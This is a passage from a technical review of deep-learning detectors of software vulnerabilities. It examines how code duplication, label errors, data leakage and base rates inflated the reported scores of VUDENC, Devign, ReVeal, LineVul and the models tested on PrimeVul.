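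The two papers report precision, recall and F1 for the six vulnerability types they share, one for word2vec and the other for CodeBERT. Of the 18 pairs of figures, 17 are identical. The exception is recall for remote code execution, at 82.2 and 82.6 per cent. Most of the accuracies differ, but all six pairs have the same digit after the decimal point, such as 97.8 and 95.8 per cent for command injection. Two different embeddings would not produce such a match by chance, and neither paper explains it.

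A calculation suggests where the figures belong. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test snippets was vulnerable:

```
share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)
```

For VUDENC, this formula puts the share of vulnerable snippets at 8 to 19 per cent, depending on the flaw type, always within half a percentage point of the share Wartschinski and colleagues report. The 2021 figures are not consistent in this way. For command injection, they imply that 34 per cent of snippets were vulnerable in the word2vec test, 37 per cent in the fastText test and 23 per cent in the CodeBERT test, although all three should have used the same data. If every commit supplied one version from before the fix and one from after it, the share should be about 50 per cent.

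The CodeBERT scores therefore fit VUDENC's experiment much better than the one Bagheri and Hegedűs describe. This removes the main evidence that contextual embeddings helped, and also the evidence that they did worse on SQL injection. The remaining comparison is between word2vec and fastText, which differ by 1.6 points in F1. Wartschinski and colleagues note that retraining the same model on the same data can shift its scores by a few points, so a gap this small does not show which embedding is better.

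### Overlapping snippets and other shortcuts

For VUDENC, Wartschinski and colleagues collected 25,040 commits and kept 1,009 after strict filtering. The system moves through each file in steps of five characters and takes the surrounding 200 or so characters as a snippet. A snippet counts as vulnerable if it overlaps code that the fix changed or deleted, or the lines next to it. Working on snippets lets VUDENC colour the suspicious parts of a file instead of flagging the whole file. With a separate model for each flaw type, it reached F1 scores between 80.1 and 90.5 per cent.

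But neighbouring snippets share nearly all their text. If Wartschinski and colleagues divided the snippets at random, most test snippets would have had near-copies in the training set, usually with the same label. They state that they tested the models on unseen data, but not whether they split the data by snippet, file or project. When they varied the step size, smaller steps consistently gave better scores. They thought this was because the model received each flaw with more of the code around it. Leakage between overlapping snippets would also raise scores at smaller step sizes.

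The LSTM's F1 differed by about 25 points between the worst and best word2vec settings. The final version used 200-dimensional vectors trained on 69.5 million tokens. Keeping strings worked better than replacing them with a generic token, which Russell and colleagues had done, and keeping rare tokens also helped. This may be because strings contain clues, such as the text of a database query. But strings and rare names can also identify a project, which helps only if code from the same project is in both the training and test sets.

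Bagheri and Hegedűs split their snippets at random, so the flawed version of a snippet could land in the training set and the repaired version in the test set. That alone would not necessarily raise the scores, because a model that had memorised the flawed version would probably mislabel the almost identical repaired version as flawed. The greater risk is the one that Ding and colleagues describe, in which one commit makes the same repair in several places. Bagheri and Hegedűs do not report how often the model classified both versions of a snippet correctly.

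Bagheri and Hegedűs reported in 2024 that their classifier, trained on code from before and after fixes, did well on held-out snippets but produced "an astonishing number of false positives" on a complete file. They attributed this to the training data, half of which was vulnerable, while most of a real file is not. The training data also came only from code close to a fix, so it included little of the ordinary code that makes up most of a program.

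They then added the rest of each file to the data, which introduced a different error. They cut out the vulnerable snippets exactly where the fix had changed the code, but divided the remaining code into blocks of equal, medium length. This made length a spurious cue that largely predicted a snippet's label. Precision and recall became implausibly high, but the classifier failed on new files cut into even blocks. The researchers found the mistake late in the project and switched to splitting all code into overlapping blocks, as VUDENC does.

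### A different classifier, a different winner

In more recent experiments on VUDENC's data, word2vec performed better, but only with one of two classifiers. *Optimizing Code Embeddings and ML Classifiers for Python Source Code Vulnerability Detection*, from September 2025, compares word2vec with CodeBERT and with GraphCodeBERT, an extension of CodeBERT that also uses how data moves between variables. The table shows the mean F1 over the seven flaw types, in per cent.

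| Classifier | word2vec | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 94.7 | 68.6 | 84.6 |
| Convolutional network | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.3 |

The convolutional network scored about 89 with the CodeBERT vectors, so the vectors must have contained information that the LSTM failed to use.

This may have more to do with the training than with the type of network. The researchers gave extra weight to the rare vulnerable snippets when they trained the convolutional network, but don't describe doing so for the LSTM. With CodeBERT, the LSTM missed many flaws, including more than half of the SQL injections. They also tuned word2vec's vector length and training time for this task, but used CodeBERT's vectors unchanged. Researchers who use CodeBERT as a detector usually continue training the transformer on labelled functions, which none of these Python comparisons did.

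The same paper reports that in 2024 Wang and colleagues tested word2vec, fastText and CodeBERT with six classifiers, and that word2vec had the best precision, recall and F1. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that word2vec is at least as good as an unadapted CodeBERT on this kind of Python data. They are weak evidence about performance on new projects, because overlapping or related snippets may again have been in both the training and test sets.

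### What the vectors encode

All these studies judge an embedding by the scores of the detector that uses it. Those scores also depend on the quality of the classifier and the data, and they may not carry over to another task. *Code2vec*, for example, builds vectors from paths through a program's syntax tree and is trained to predict method names. *A Survey on Machine Learning Techniques for Source Code Analysis* (2021) notes that using the same approach for another task requires tuning and choosing suitable features.

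*Semantic Source Code Models Using Identifier Embeddings* (2019) presents fastText vectors for the names in more than 13,000 repositories, with a separate model for each of six languages. Naming conventions differ between these languages, so vectors that work well for Python may not work as well for C.

Wartschinski and colleagues believed that the embedding itself could not be evaluated, only the LSTM that used it. But there is a direct way to test part of what it encodes, which is to compare the vectors with human judgements. Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel (2019), in *IdBench*, asked 500 software developers about pairs of names from JavaScript code. The developers rated how related two names were, and how similar they were in the sense that one could replace the other. The averaged ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how far apart the two can be:

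| Pair of names | Relatedness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `substr`, `substring` | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| `rows`, `columns` | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| `setInterval`, `clearInterval` | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| `item`, `entry` | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Wainakh and colleagues then compared five learned embeddings and two simple measures of spelling with the developers' ratings. A version of fastText matched the relatedness ratings well, and better than any other method. No method matched the similarity ratings well, and the simple spelling measures did better than some of the learned embeddings. Several embeddings placed names with opposite meanings, such as `rows` and `cols`, close together.

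That kind of error matters for security. Python's `html.escape` turns a script's characters into harmless text, and `html.unescape` reverses this. The two names appear in similar code and share most of their letters, but swapping one for the other can create a cross-site scripting flaw.

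## ReVeal (2020): duplicated code and the fall in scores on real projects

By 2020, researchers had reported F1 scores above 80 per cent for several learned detectors, mostly on synthetic code. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) ran four published detectors on functions from real projects, and the scores fell by more than half on average. The four were VulDeePecker, SySeVR, the convolutional network of Russell and colleagues, and Devign, which treats code as a graph. Chakraborty and colleagues attributed the fall partly to duplicated code and built their own detector, ReVeal.

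### Devign: code as a graph

A sequence model receives code as a line of tokens, so related pieces can be far apart. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, gave their network a graph instead. Its nodes come from the syntax tree, which divides a function into statements, statements into expressions, and expressions into single names, numbers and operators. Several kinds of edge connect them:

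- Syntax edges join each piece of code to the larger piece that contains it.
- Control-flow edges join each statement to the ones that can run next. In the repaired `greet`, the length check leads to both `return` and `strcpy`.
- Data-flow edges join each use of a variable to the last place where the program read or wrote it, and join an assigned variable to the values it came from.
- Token-order edges join neighbouring tokens, as in a sequence.

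The repaired `greet` has a data-flow edge that the flawed version lacks. It runs from the `name` inside `strcpy` to the `name` inside `strlen`, because the program last read `name` there.

Each node starts with a word2vec vector for its code and a number for its type. The network then updates every node v from its neighbours u:

```
m[v] = Σ over edge types p, Σ over neighbours u along p, of (W[p] × h[u] + b)
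h[v] = GRU(h[v], m[v])
```

Devign learns a separate matrix W[p] for each edge type, so a control-flow neighbour can affect a node differently from a syntax neighbour. The GRU determines how much of the node's old vector remains. Devign repeats the update six times, which lets information travel up to six edges. Convolutional layers then classify the whole function.

Devign had an F1 of 73.3 per cent on 58,965 functions from the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg, compared with 65.6 for a bidirectional LSTM and 60.1 for a convolutional network. About 47 per cent of the functions are labelled vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of 63.9, which is higher than the convolutional network's score and close to the LSTM's. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the vulnerable share of the test data to 10 per cent, Devign's F1 fell to 27.3 and the LSTM's to 16.6.

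The graph's extra edges also helped less than one might expect. Adding them to the token-order edges raised Devign's accuracy from 70.8 to 72.3 per cent and its F1 from 68.5 to 73.3.

### Functions from Chromium and Debian

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted test data in which both the code and the labels came from real projects. From Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and Debian's Linux kernel, they collected patches marked as security fixes in the projects' issue trackers. They labelled the functions by the usual rule for fixing commits and added the unchanged functions from the patched files, labelled "clean".

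The ReVeal dataset has 18,169 functions, 9.16 per cent of them vulnerable. Including the unchanged functions makes the task more realistic, because a developer who scans a file has to pick out the flawed function from the others. As in other datasets built this way, some of the labels will be wrong.

The researchers also used the public part of Devign's data, 22,361 functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, of which 45 per cent are vulnerable. They first trained each detector on its original kind of data and tested it on the real projects. They then retrained it on the real projects, using 30 random splits and reporting the median score.

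### Scores before and after

The table gives F1 in per cent. The last row is a calculation from the share of vulnerable functions.

| Detector | Originally reported | Original training, tested on Chromium and Debian | Retrained, Chromium and Debian | Retrained, FFmpeg and QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 35.2 |
| SySeVR | 85.2 | 10.4 | 30.3 | 56.0 |
| Russell and colleagues (Draper data) | 56.6 | 23.7 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
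| Devign | 73.3 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 57.2 |
| Flagging every function | | 16.8 | 16.8 | 62.1 |

Across all the tests, F1 fell by an average of 73 per cent without retraining and 54 per cent with it. After retraining, VulDeePecker and the network from Russell et al. did worse on Chromium and Debian than a program that flags everything as vulnerable, and all four models did worse than such a program on FFmpeg and QEMU.

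The lower base rate explains part of the fall. If VulDeePecker had kept its original recall and false positive rate on data with 9.16 per cent vulnerable functions, its F1 would have dropped from 85.4 to about 72. Its F1 actually dropped to 15.7 even after retraining, so most of the loss must have other causes.

The results with retraining are more reliable than those without it. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of the test set that was vulnerable, and for the retrained detectors this comes out close to the stated share. For Russell and colleagues' network with its original Draper training, the published figures imply that about 30 per cent of the Chromium and Debian functions were vulnerable, over three times the stated share. With Juliet training, they imply about 60 per cent.

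Devign's lower score on FFmpeg and QEMU needs a separate explanation, because Zhou and colleagues had trained it on the same projects. They had not released their code, so Chakraborty and colleagues wrote their own version, which did not reproduce the published result. Zhou and colleagues describe a training set and a validation set but no test set. If they stopped training when the validation score was best and then reported that score, the published score would be too high.

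### How copies raise a score

Duplicated code could explain why the original scores were so high. Imagine a model that memorises its training set and learns nothing else. Its test set has 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable. If a test function has a copy in the training set, the model repeats the stored label and is right. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. If d is the share of test functions with a copy, then

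accuracy = d + (1 − d) × 0.5.

| Test functions with a copy | Right from memory | Right by guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 60% |
| 400 | 400 | 300 | 70% |
| 680 | 680 | 160 | 84% |

In every row, the model does no better than chance on new code. Duplication raises F1 more when vulnerable functions are rare. If 10 per cent of the functions are vulnerable and the model flags a random 10 per cent of those it has not memorised, having copies of 68 per cent of the test set in the training data raises its F1 from about 0.10 to 0.71.

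A real model also learns something general, and its accuracy on new code can be found by removing the copies from its test score. Suppose a detector gets 90 of 100 test functions right, including all 60 that are copies. It then gets 30 of the 40 new functions right, so its accuracy on new code is 75 per cent.

The assumption that models get the copies right nearly holds in a related field. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines models that classify malicious programs converted into images. The models correctly classified 94.1 to 100 per cent of the test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing duplicates lowered overall accuracy, and the experiments showed that the loss of those copies caused the drop, rather than the smaller training set.

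Copies raise the score only if they have the same label, which a flawed function and its repaired version do not.

### Finding exact and near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find. A program removes spaces and comments from each function, calculates a hash (a short value computed from the remaining text), and looks for functions with the same hash. Changing a single name changes the hash, so this method misses slightly edited copies.

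Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for near-duplicates by comparing the names and literal values, such as numbers and strings, in each pair of files. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two files each contain 20 different names and values, and share 18 of them. Together they contain 22 different ones, so their similarity is 18/22, or 0.82. If they shared only 17, it would be 17/23, or 0.74. Allamanis counted two files as duplicates only if their similarity was at least 0.8 on this measure and at least 0.7 on a second one that also counts how often each item occurs.

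All 200 pairs checked from those found this way were real duplicates, but the check did not measure how many duplicates the method missed. The method skips files with fewer than 20 names and values, which would exclude a function as short as `greet`, and it would miss a copy with most of its variables renamed. Russell and colleagues' comparison of simplified tokens catches renamed copies, but it can also match functions that do different things.

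Allamanis applied the method to ten datasets used for machine learning on code. Their builders had already tried to remove exact copies, but between 4.7 and 68.7 per cent of the files in each dataset were still duplicates. In one large Java collection, a random split left 24.1 per cent of the test files with a near-copy in the training set. Splitting by project reduced this to 8.9 per cent.

The effect of duplicates on scores depended on the task. A small network that predicted the next token in JavaScript files was right 55.1 per cent of the time with the copies in the test set and 49.1 per cent without them. When only names were counted, its accuracy fell by about half, from 17.7 to 8.6 per cent. Larger versions of the network gained more from the copies, so duplicates can make a large model look better than a small one when the large model has only memorised more.

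Allamanis argues that whether to remove duplicates depends on how people will use the model. Keeping some duplicates can make sense in vulnerability detection, because programmers copy flawed code and finding the copies is useful. But tools such as VUDDY already find near-copies by comparing functions directly. A learned detector is supposed to find flaws that nobody has recorded, and a test set full of copies does not measure whether it can.

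### Did duplicates cause the fall?

Chakraborty and colleagues counted the duplicates in each dataset after the detectors had processed the code. The table gives them in per cent.

| Data | Before processing | VulDeePecker's processing | SySeVR's processing | Russell and colleagues' processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic or partly synthetic data | | 67.3 | 62.0 | 68.6 (Juliet) |
| Chromium and Debian | 0.6 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
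| FFmpeg and QEMU | 0.2 | 19.6 | 22.1 | 20.5 |

The detectors' own processing created most of the duplicates in the real code. If one function calls `strcpy(buf, name)` and another calls `strcpy(title, input)`, renaming the variables turns both into `strcpy(VAR1, VAR2)`. Slicing adds more duplicates because it discards the lines where two functions differ and can extract the same lines from several starting points.

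Nong and colleagues cite this study for the claim that up to 68 per cent of training and test pairs are near-duplicates. The table supports a weaker claim, because it gives the share of duplicates within each dataset, and some of those copies would fall on the same side of a training-test split. The 68.6 per cent figure is also unlikely to describe the data behind Russell and colleagues' published Juliet score, because they removed functions with matching tokens before training.

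High duplicate rates in the old data and low scores on the new data are consistent with duplicates having inflated the original results. But the study did not retest the detectors on the old data without the duplicates, so it can't show how much of the fall the duplicates caused. The new data also differs in many other ways, including its base rate of vulnerable code and the complexity of its code.

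In the Chromium and Debian data, duplicates may even have lowered VulDeePecker's score. The dataset includes each vulnerable function along with its repaired version, and some of these pairs will have become identical gadgets with opposite labels, as `greet` would.

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*. They report duplication rates between 17 and 99 per cent in Big-Vul, Devign, D2A and Juliet. Removing the duplicates reduced the measured performance of LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, by up to 82 per cent.

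### Irrelevant tokens

Chakraborty and colleagues also checked which parts of the code the detectors relied on. For the token-based models they used Lemna, which estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction. Russell and colleagues' network correctly labeled one function from the Draper data as vulnerable, but the tokens with the highest Lemna scores were in two lines near the top. The lines that the researchers identified as vulnerable were further down and called `sprintf`, which writes text into memory without checking that it fits.

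The problem in this example may lie in the label as much as in the model. The `sprintf` calls write short fixed strings such as "Ethernet", which are dangerous only if the destination buffer is very small. The Draper labels come from static analysers, so the reported vulnerability could be a false warning.

In a second example, from FFmpeg, the graph model detected a flaw that the token-based models missed. The lines it relied on shared variables with the flawed line, as one would hope. However, the researchers measured importance differently for the graph model, and they illustrated their conclusion with single functions without counting how often each pattern occurred. Arp and colleagues' later count over VulDeePecker's whole training set is stronger evidence that token-based models rely on artefacts.

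### The remedy and its score

ReVeal combines a graph network like Devign's with two changes to training. It converts each function into a graph, runs the network on it, and sums the node vectors into one vector for the function.

The next step balances the training data with a method called SMOTE. It randomly deletes clean examples and creates artificial vulnerable ones, until the two classes are equally large. To create an example, it takes the vector x of a vulnerable function and the vector n of a similar vulnerable function, and picks a random point between them:

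```
new example = x + t × (n − x)        t between 0 and 1
```

Finally, a small network learns to separate the classes. Its training objective penalises wrong answers and also pushes each function to be closer, by a fixed margin, to a function from its own class than to one from the other.

On Chromium and Debian, ReVeal reached an F1 of 41.3 per cent, 11 points more than SySeVR, the next best. Its recall was 60.9 per cent and its precision 30.9 per cent, so it missed about two in five vulnerable functions and more than two thirds of its alarms were false. On FFmpeg and QEMU its F1 was 64.4 per cent, only just above the 62.1 per cent that flagging every function as vulnerable would achieve.

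The paper's summary reports improvements of up to 33.57 per cent in precision and 128.38 per cent in recall over the best earlier model, but these gains come from two different versions of ReVeal. The precision gain comes from a version without balancing, which found only 15.1 per cent of the vulnerable functions. The full version produced the recall gain, but its precision is lower than Devign's.

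Removing one part at a time shows what helped on Chromium and Debian:

| Version of ReVeal | F1, per cent |
|---|---|
| Full system | 41.3 |
| Support vector machine as the final classifier | 39.9 |
| Without the graph network | 39.1 |
| Random forest as the final classifier | 25.3 |
| Without balancing | 22.4 |

Balancing the data added nearly 19 points, while the graph network added about two. Without that network, ReVeal adds up the starting vectors of all the nodes and ignores the edges between them, much like a bag of words. The graph network helped more on FFmpeg and QEMU, where it raised accuracy from 53.9 to 62.5 per cent, although F1 rose by less than a point. Devign, which also uses a graph, scored about the same as SySeVR on both datasets after retraining.

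ReVeal did not remove the risk of leakage either. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that it avoids duplication because different functions get different vectors, but near-copies will still get similar vectors, which a model can recognise. They also split the functions at random, so both the training and test sets contained Chromium and Debian code of all ages.

In another check, the researchers kept only patches that changed a single function, to exclude those that mixed unrelated changes, and ReVeal's F1 fell to 26.3 per cent. One possible reason is that a random split could no longer put some functions from a patch in the training set and others in the test set. The smaller amount of training data or a different base rate could also explain the fall.

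Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), a different team from ReVeal's, found in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* that 15 per cent of the vulnerable functions in the ReVeal data also appear there labelled as not vulnerable. This happens when a function is unchanged in one security patch and repaired in a later one. They then tested ReVeal and three other detectors on all the code of ten projects. Precision fell by up to 95 percentage points and F1 by up to 91 across the four detectors.

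Their test set has 1,110 known vulnerable functions among more than 900,000. On this set, even a detector with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate would have a precision of about 2 per cent. Much of the fall in precision would therefore happen even if the detectors recognised flaws as well as before.

### Leakage in newer datasets

Duplicates remain common in vulnerability data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) compares seven datasets and reports the highest rate in CVEfixes, where 54 per cent of the pairs of flawed and fixed code were redundant. *BioDefect* (2026) explains that the usual collection method produces copies because, when a file goes through several security patches, a function that none of them changes can enter the dataset once for each patch.

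Of the 90 datasets in the audit by Nong and colleagues, 49 do not address leakage and another five use a random split without removing duplicates, so 54 have no effective protection. Fifteen rely mainly on removing duplicates. The researchers deliberately selected well-known and unusual datasets, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. They found that protection improved for a time, then declined, and that among datasets of code samples it was about as common in 2026 as before 2024.

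Splitting by project only partly solves the duplication problem, as in Allamanis's Java collection. *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs* (2026) reports a similar problem in compiled programs. Even after a split by software package, about 15.9 per cent of the labelled functions overlapped between the training and test sets.

Duplicated code also inflates the scores of tools that detect passwords and other secrets left in code. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) studied SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 examples from GitHub. They compared the 200 characters before and after each secret and found that 69.3 per cent of the examples were exact duplicates and 8.7 per cent were near-duplicates.

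They then trained four models on part of the collection. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

| Model | All examples | Exact duplicates removed | Tested only on unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
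| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GraphCodeBERT, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The training data also changed between the columns, so leakage may not explain the whole fall. The fully trained GraphCodeBERT lost the least, although Allamanis had found that larger models gained more from duplicates. GraphCodeBERT had already learned from 2.3 million other functions, so it may have relied less on memorising this collection.

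## PrimeVul (2024): corrected labels, splits by date and tests on patched pairs

ReVeal's F1 on real projects was 41.3 per cent in 2020. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) reported an F1 of 91 per cent for a transformer tested on functions from real C and C++ programs, with a precision of 97 per cent and a recall of 86 per cent. The best earlier detector in its comparison, a graph network called IVDetect, reached about 35 per cent. But when Ding and colleagues tested similar transformers on PrimeVul, a dataset with more accurate labels and a split by date, the models missed nearly all the vulnerable functions.

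### LineVul and the Big-Vul dataset

LineVul reads a function as plain text. Its subword tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. The function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul` becomes `un`, `Prem`, `ul`, `Sk`, `Image`, `To`, `Prem` and `ul`. CodeBERT processes these tokens, and a final layer classifies the function.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn built LineVul by fine-tuning CodeBERT. They continued to train CodeBERT's own weights on labelled functions, which the Python studies did not do. LineVul also uses CodeBERT's attention weights to rank a function's lines from most to least suspicious. Its top-10 accuracy, or how often a flawed line is among the ten highest-ranked, was 65 per cent.

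The labelled functions came from Big-Vul, a 2020 dataset. According to *Learning to Quantize Vulnerability Patterns and Match to Locate Statement-Level Vulnerabilities* (2023), it has about 188,000 functions from 348 GitHub projects and covers 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types. Its builders followed patches linked to CVE records and labelled as vulnerable every function that a patch changed. About 5.8 per cent of the functions have this label, so flagging every function would give an F1 of only 11 per cent. A high base rate therefore does not explain LineVul's F1 of 91 per cent.

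Part of LineVul's score came from a formatting mistake. *StagedVulBERT* (2024) reports that LineVul's preprocessing had removed the indentation from the vulnerable functions. Indentation does not affect what a C program does, but its absence revealed which functions were labelled vulnerable. Without this spurious cue, LineVul kept most of its score, with an F1 of 85.7 per cent. Croft and colleagues also trained LineVul on Big-Vul without preprocessing the data, and their precision and recall correspond to an F1 of about 84 per cent.

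### How many labels are wrong

Big-Vul has about 10,900 functions labelled vulnerable, almost three for every vulnerability. Many of these labels are wrong, although some flaws do involve several functions. Croft and colleagues drew 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers read each function, its commit and any available description of the flaw, and judged whether the changed lines were related to the flaw.

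| Dataset | Source of the "vulnerable" labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Written as flawed examples | 0% |
| Devign | Commits selected by keyword, then by hand | 20% |
| Big-Vul | Patches linked to CVE records | 46% |
| D2A | Analyser warnings that disappeared after a fix | 71% |

With samples of this size, the percentages could be off by about ten points.

Of the 32 wrong labels in the Big-Vul sample, 15 came from linking a vulnerability to the wrong commit. Most of these errors involved Chromium, which supplies 36 per cent of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. Another nine functions had changed only to accommodate the fix, for example because a function they call now takes different arguments. The other eight had changes unrelated to the vulnerability, such as replacing a number with a named constant of the same value.

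*R+R* (2025) describes similar errors in a dataset that combines Big-Vul with CVEfixes, including correct code labelled as flawed and incomplete repairs.

The number of wrong labels also depends on what counts as a vulnerable function. Ding and colleagues found 76 per cent of the Devign labels wrong, compared with 20 per cent in the audit by Croft and colleagues. Croft and colleagues accepted the label "vulnerable" for functions that call a vulnerable function, and also in doubtful cases. Ding and colleagues required the function to be a security risk by itself, a stricter definition that makes sense for a model that receives one function at a time.

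The definition explains only part of the difference. Ding and colleagues judged 58 per cent of their Devign sample to be irrelevant to security, mostly because the commit did not fix a vulnerability. One of the commit messages was about removing "ad-hoc leak checking code". The two teams evidently disagreed about what many of the commits did, which shows how hard it is even for specialists to label them correctly.

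Wrong labels affect both what a model learns and how researchers score it. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on each dataset and tested it on the functions whose labels they had checked. The datasets labelled all of these functions vulnerable, so every alarm counted as correct under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, precision was 71 per cent on Devign, 50 per cent on Big-Vul and 20 per cent on D2A, slightly below the shares of functions with correct labels (80, 54 and 29 per cent). LineVul was therefore at least as likely to flag a wrongly labelled function as a truly vulnerable one.

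Nie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, measured how label errors affect several mainstream detectors. In the worst case, the errors lowered F1 by an average of 20.7 per cent. Two methods for cleaning the data improved performance by an average of 10.4 per cent.

### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

Checking every label by hand would have limited the size of the dataset. SVEN, the most accurate earlier collection, has correct labels for 94 per cent of its vulnerable functions, but it contains only about 800 of them. Ding and colleagues looked for automatic rules that would come close to this accuracy.

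They merged the security-related commits from Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, and left out Devign because of its many irrelevant commits. They then labelled the old version of a changed function as vulnerable only if it satisfied one of two rules:

- OneFunc: it is the only function that the commit changed.
- NVDCheck: the description in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) names the function, or it names the file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

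If a commit changes only `greet`, the first rule, OneFunc, labels `greet` as vulnerable. If the commit also changes three functions that call `greet`, OneFunc labels none of the four. The second rule, NVDCheck, would still label `greet` if the NVD description mentioned it by name. The researchers checked 50 functions for each rule and found that 86 per cent of the OneFunc labels and 92 per cent of the NVDCheck labels were correct.

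These rules favour flaws with a small repair or a precise public description, and exclude many that developers repaired in several places at once. As a result, PrimeVul is more accurate than its sources but probably less representative of vulnerabilities as a whole.

The researchers removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes of the functions, ignoring spaces, tabs and line breaks. In Big-Vul, 12.7 per cent of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set, whereas none do in PrimeVul.

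PrimeVul splits its functions by commit date, with 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing, and keeps all functions from one commit in the same set. It contains roughly 7,000 vulnerable and 229,000 safe functions from 755 projects. The test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions.

### From 68 to 3 per cent

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on Big-Vul and tested them on both Big-Vul and PrimeVul. They also trained the same models on PrimeVul. The table gives F1 in per cent, and its last row is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions.

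| Model and number of parameters | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, 60 million | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT, 125 million | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UniXcoder, 125 million | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5, 7 billion | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| Flagging every function | 10.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

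The best-known result is StarCoder2's fall in F1 from 68.26 to 3.09 per cent. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged about 82 of the 25,911 test functions, 12 of them correctly, and missed the other 683 vulnerable functions. Its accuracy was still 97.1 per cent, slightly less than the 97.3 per cent that a program would get by flagging nothing.

Training on PrimeVul helped only a little. After this training, StarCoder2 found about 85 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raised about 162 false alarms. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

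CodeBERT's score on Big-Vul also casts doubt on LineVul's. Both models are CodeBERT fine-tuned on that dataset, yet Ding and colleagues measured an F1 of 62.9 per cent for CodeBERT, while Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported 91 per cent for LineVul. The indentation explains only a few points of this gap, so the rest must come from other differences in preparing the data or training the model.

### Missed flaws at a fixed false-alarm rate

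F1 depends on the base rate and on the threshold for an alarm, so it is a poor way to compare results from two datasets. Ding and colleagues introduced the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), which avoids both problems. It sets a limit on the false positive rate, 0.5 per cent in their tests, and measures what share of the vulnerable functions the detector misses within this limit:

```
VD-S = FN / (TP + FN),   with FP / (FP + TN) at most 0.5%
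```

To calculate it, one lowers the threshold on the model's output until 0.5 per cent of the safe functions raise an alarm. Vulnerable functions still below the threshold count as missed, so a lower score is better.

On PrimeVul, the limit allows 126 false alarms. CodeBERT had the best score of the five models, 88.8 per cent, which means it found 78 of the 695 vulnerable functions. A developer would have to read about 200 alarms, and more than a third would be real. That might be an acceptable amount of work, but the detector would miss almost nine in ten vulnerable functions.

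The right limit on the false positive rate depends on the project. In a program with 100,000 safe functions, even a rate of 0.5 per cent means 500 false alarms.

### What caused the fall

PrimeVul differs from Big-Vul in its labels, duplicates, dates and base rate. Ding and colleagues did not change these one at a time, but their figures and the experiments by Croft and colleagues allow some estimates of the separate effects.

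PrimeVul's lower base rate accounts for a modest part of the fall in F1. StarCoder2's scores on Big-Vul imply a recall of about 71 per cent and a false positive rate of about 2.2 per cent, assuming the test set had Big-Vul's usual share of vulnerable functions. With the same rates on PrimeVul, where only 2.7 per cent of the test functions are vulnerable, F1 would fall from 68 to about 56. VD-S, which does not depend on the base rate, also became much worse. When StarCoder2 was trained and tested on the same dataset, with its false positive rate limited to 0.5 per cent, it found 31 per cent of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul and 10 per cent in PrimeVul.

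A shortage of vulnerable examples in training might also have held the models back. The researchers tested this with UniXcoder by weighting errors on vulnerable functions 5 to 40 times as heavily during training. F1 rose by a few points at best, and VD-S stayed around 90 per cent.

Exact duplicates explain little of StarCoder2's F1 on Big-Vul. Removing them from the test set would lower it by about four points, even if the model had recognised every copied function. Croft and colleagues removed near-copies as well and found no significant change in LineVul's score on Big-Vul, although duplicates mattered a great deal on D2A.

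The effect of splitting by date is less clear. Croft and colleagues sorted each dataset by date, trained LineVul on the oldest 40 per cent and tested it on five later periods. Performance did not fall significantly as the gap between training and test data grew. But every test period came after the training data, so the experiment does not measure how much performance falls when a split by date replaces a random one.

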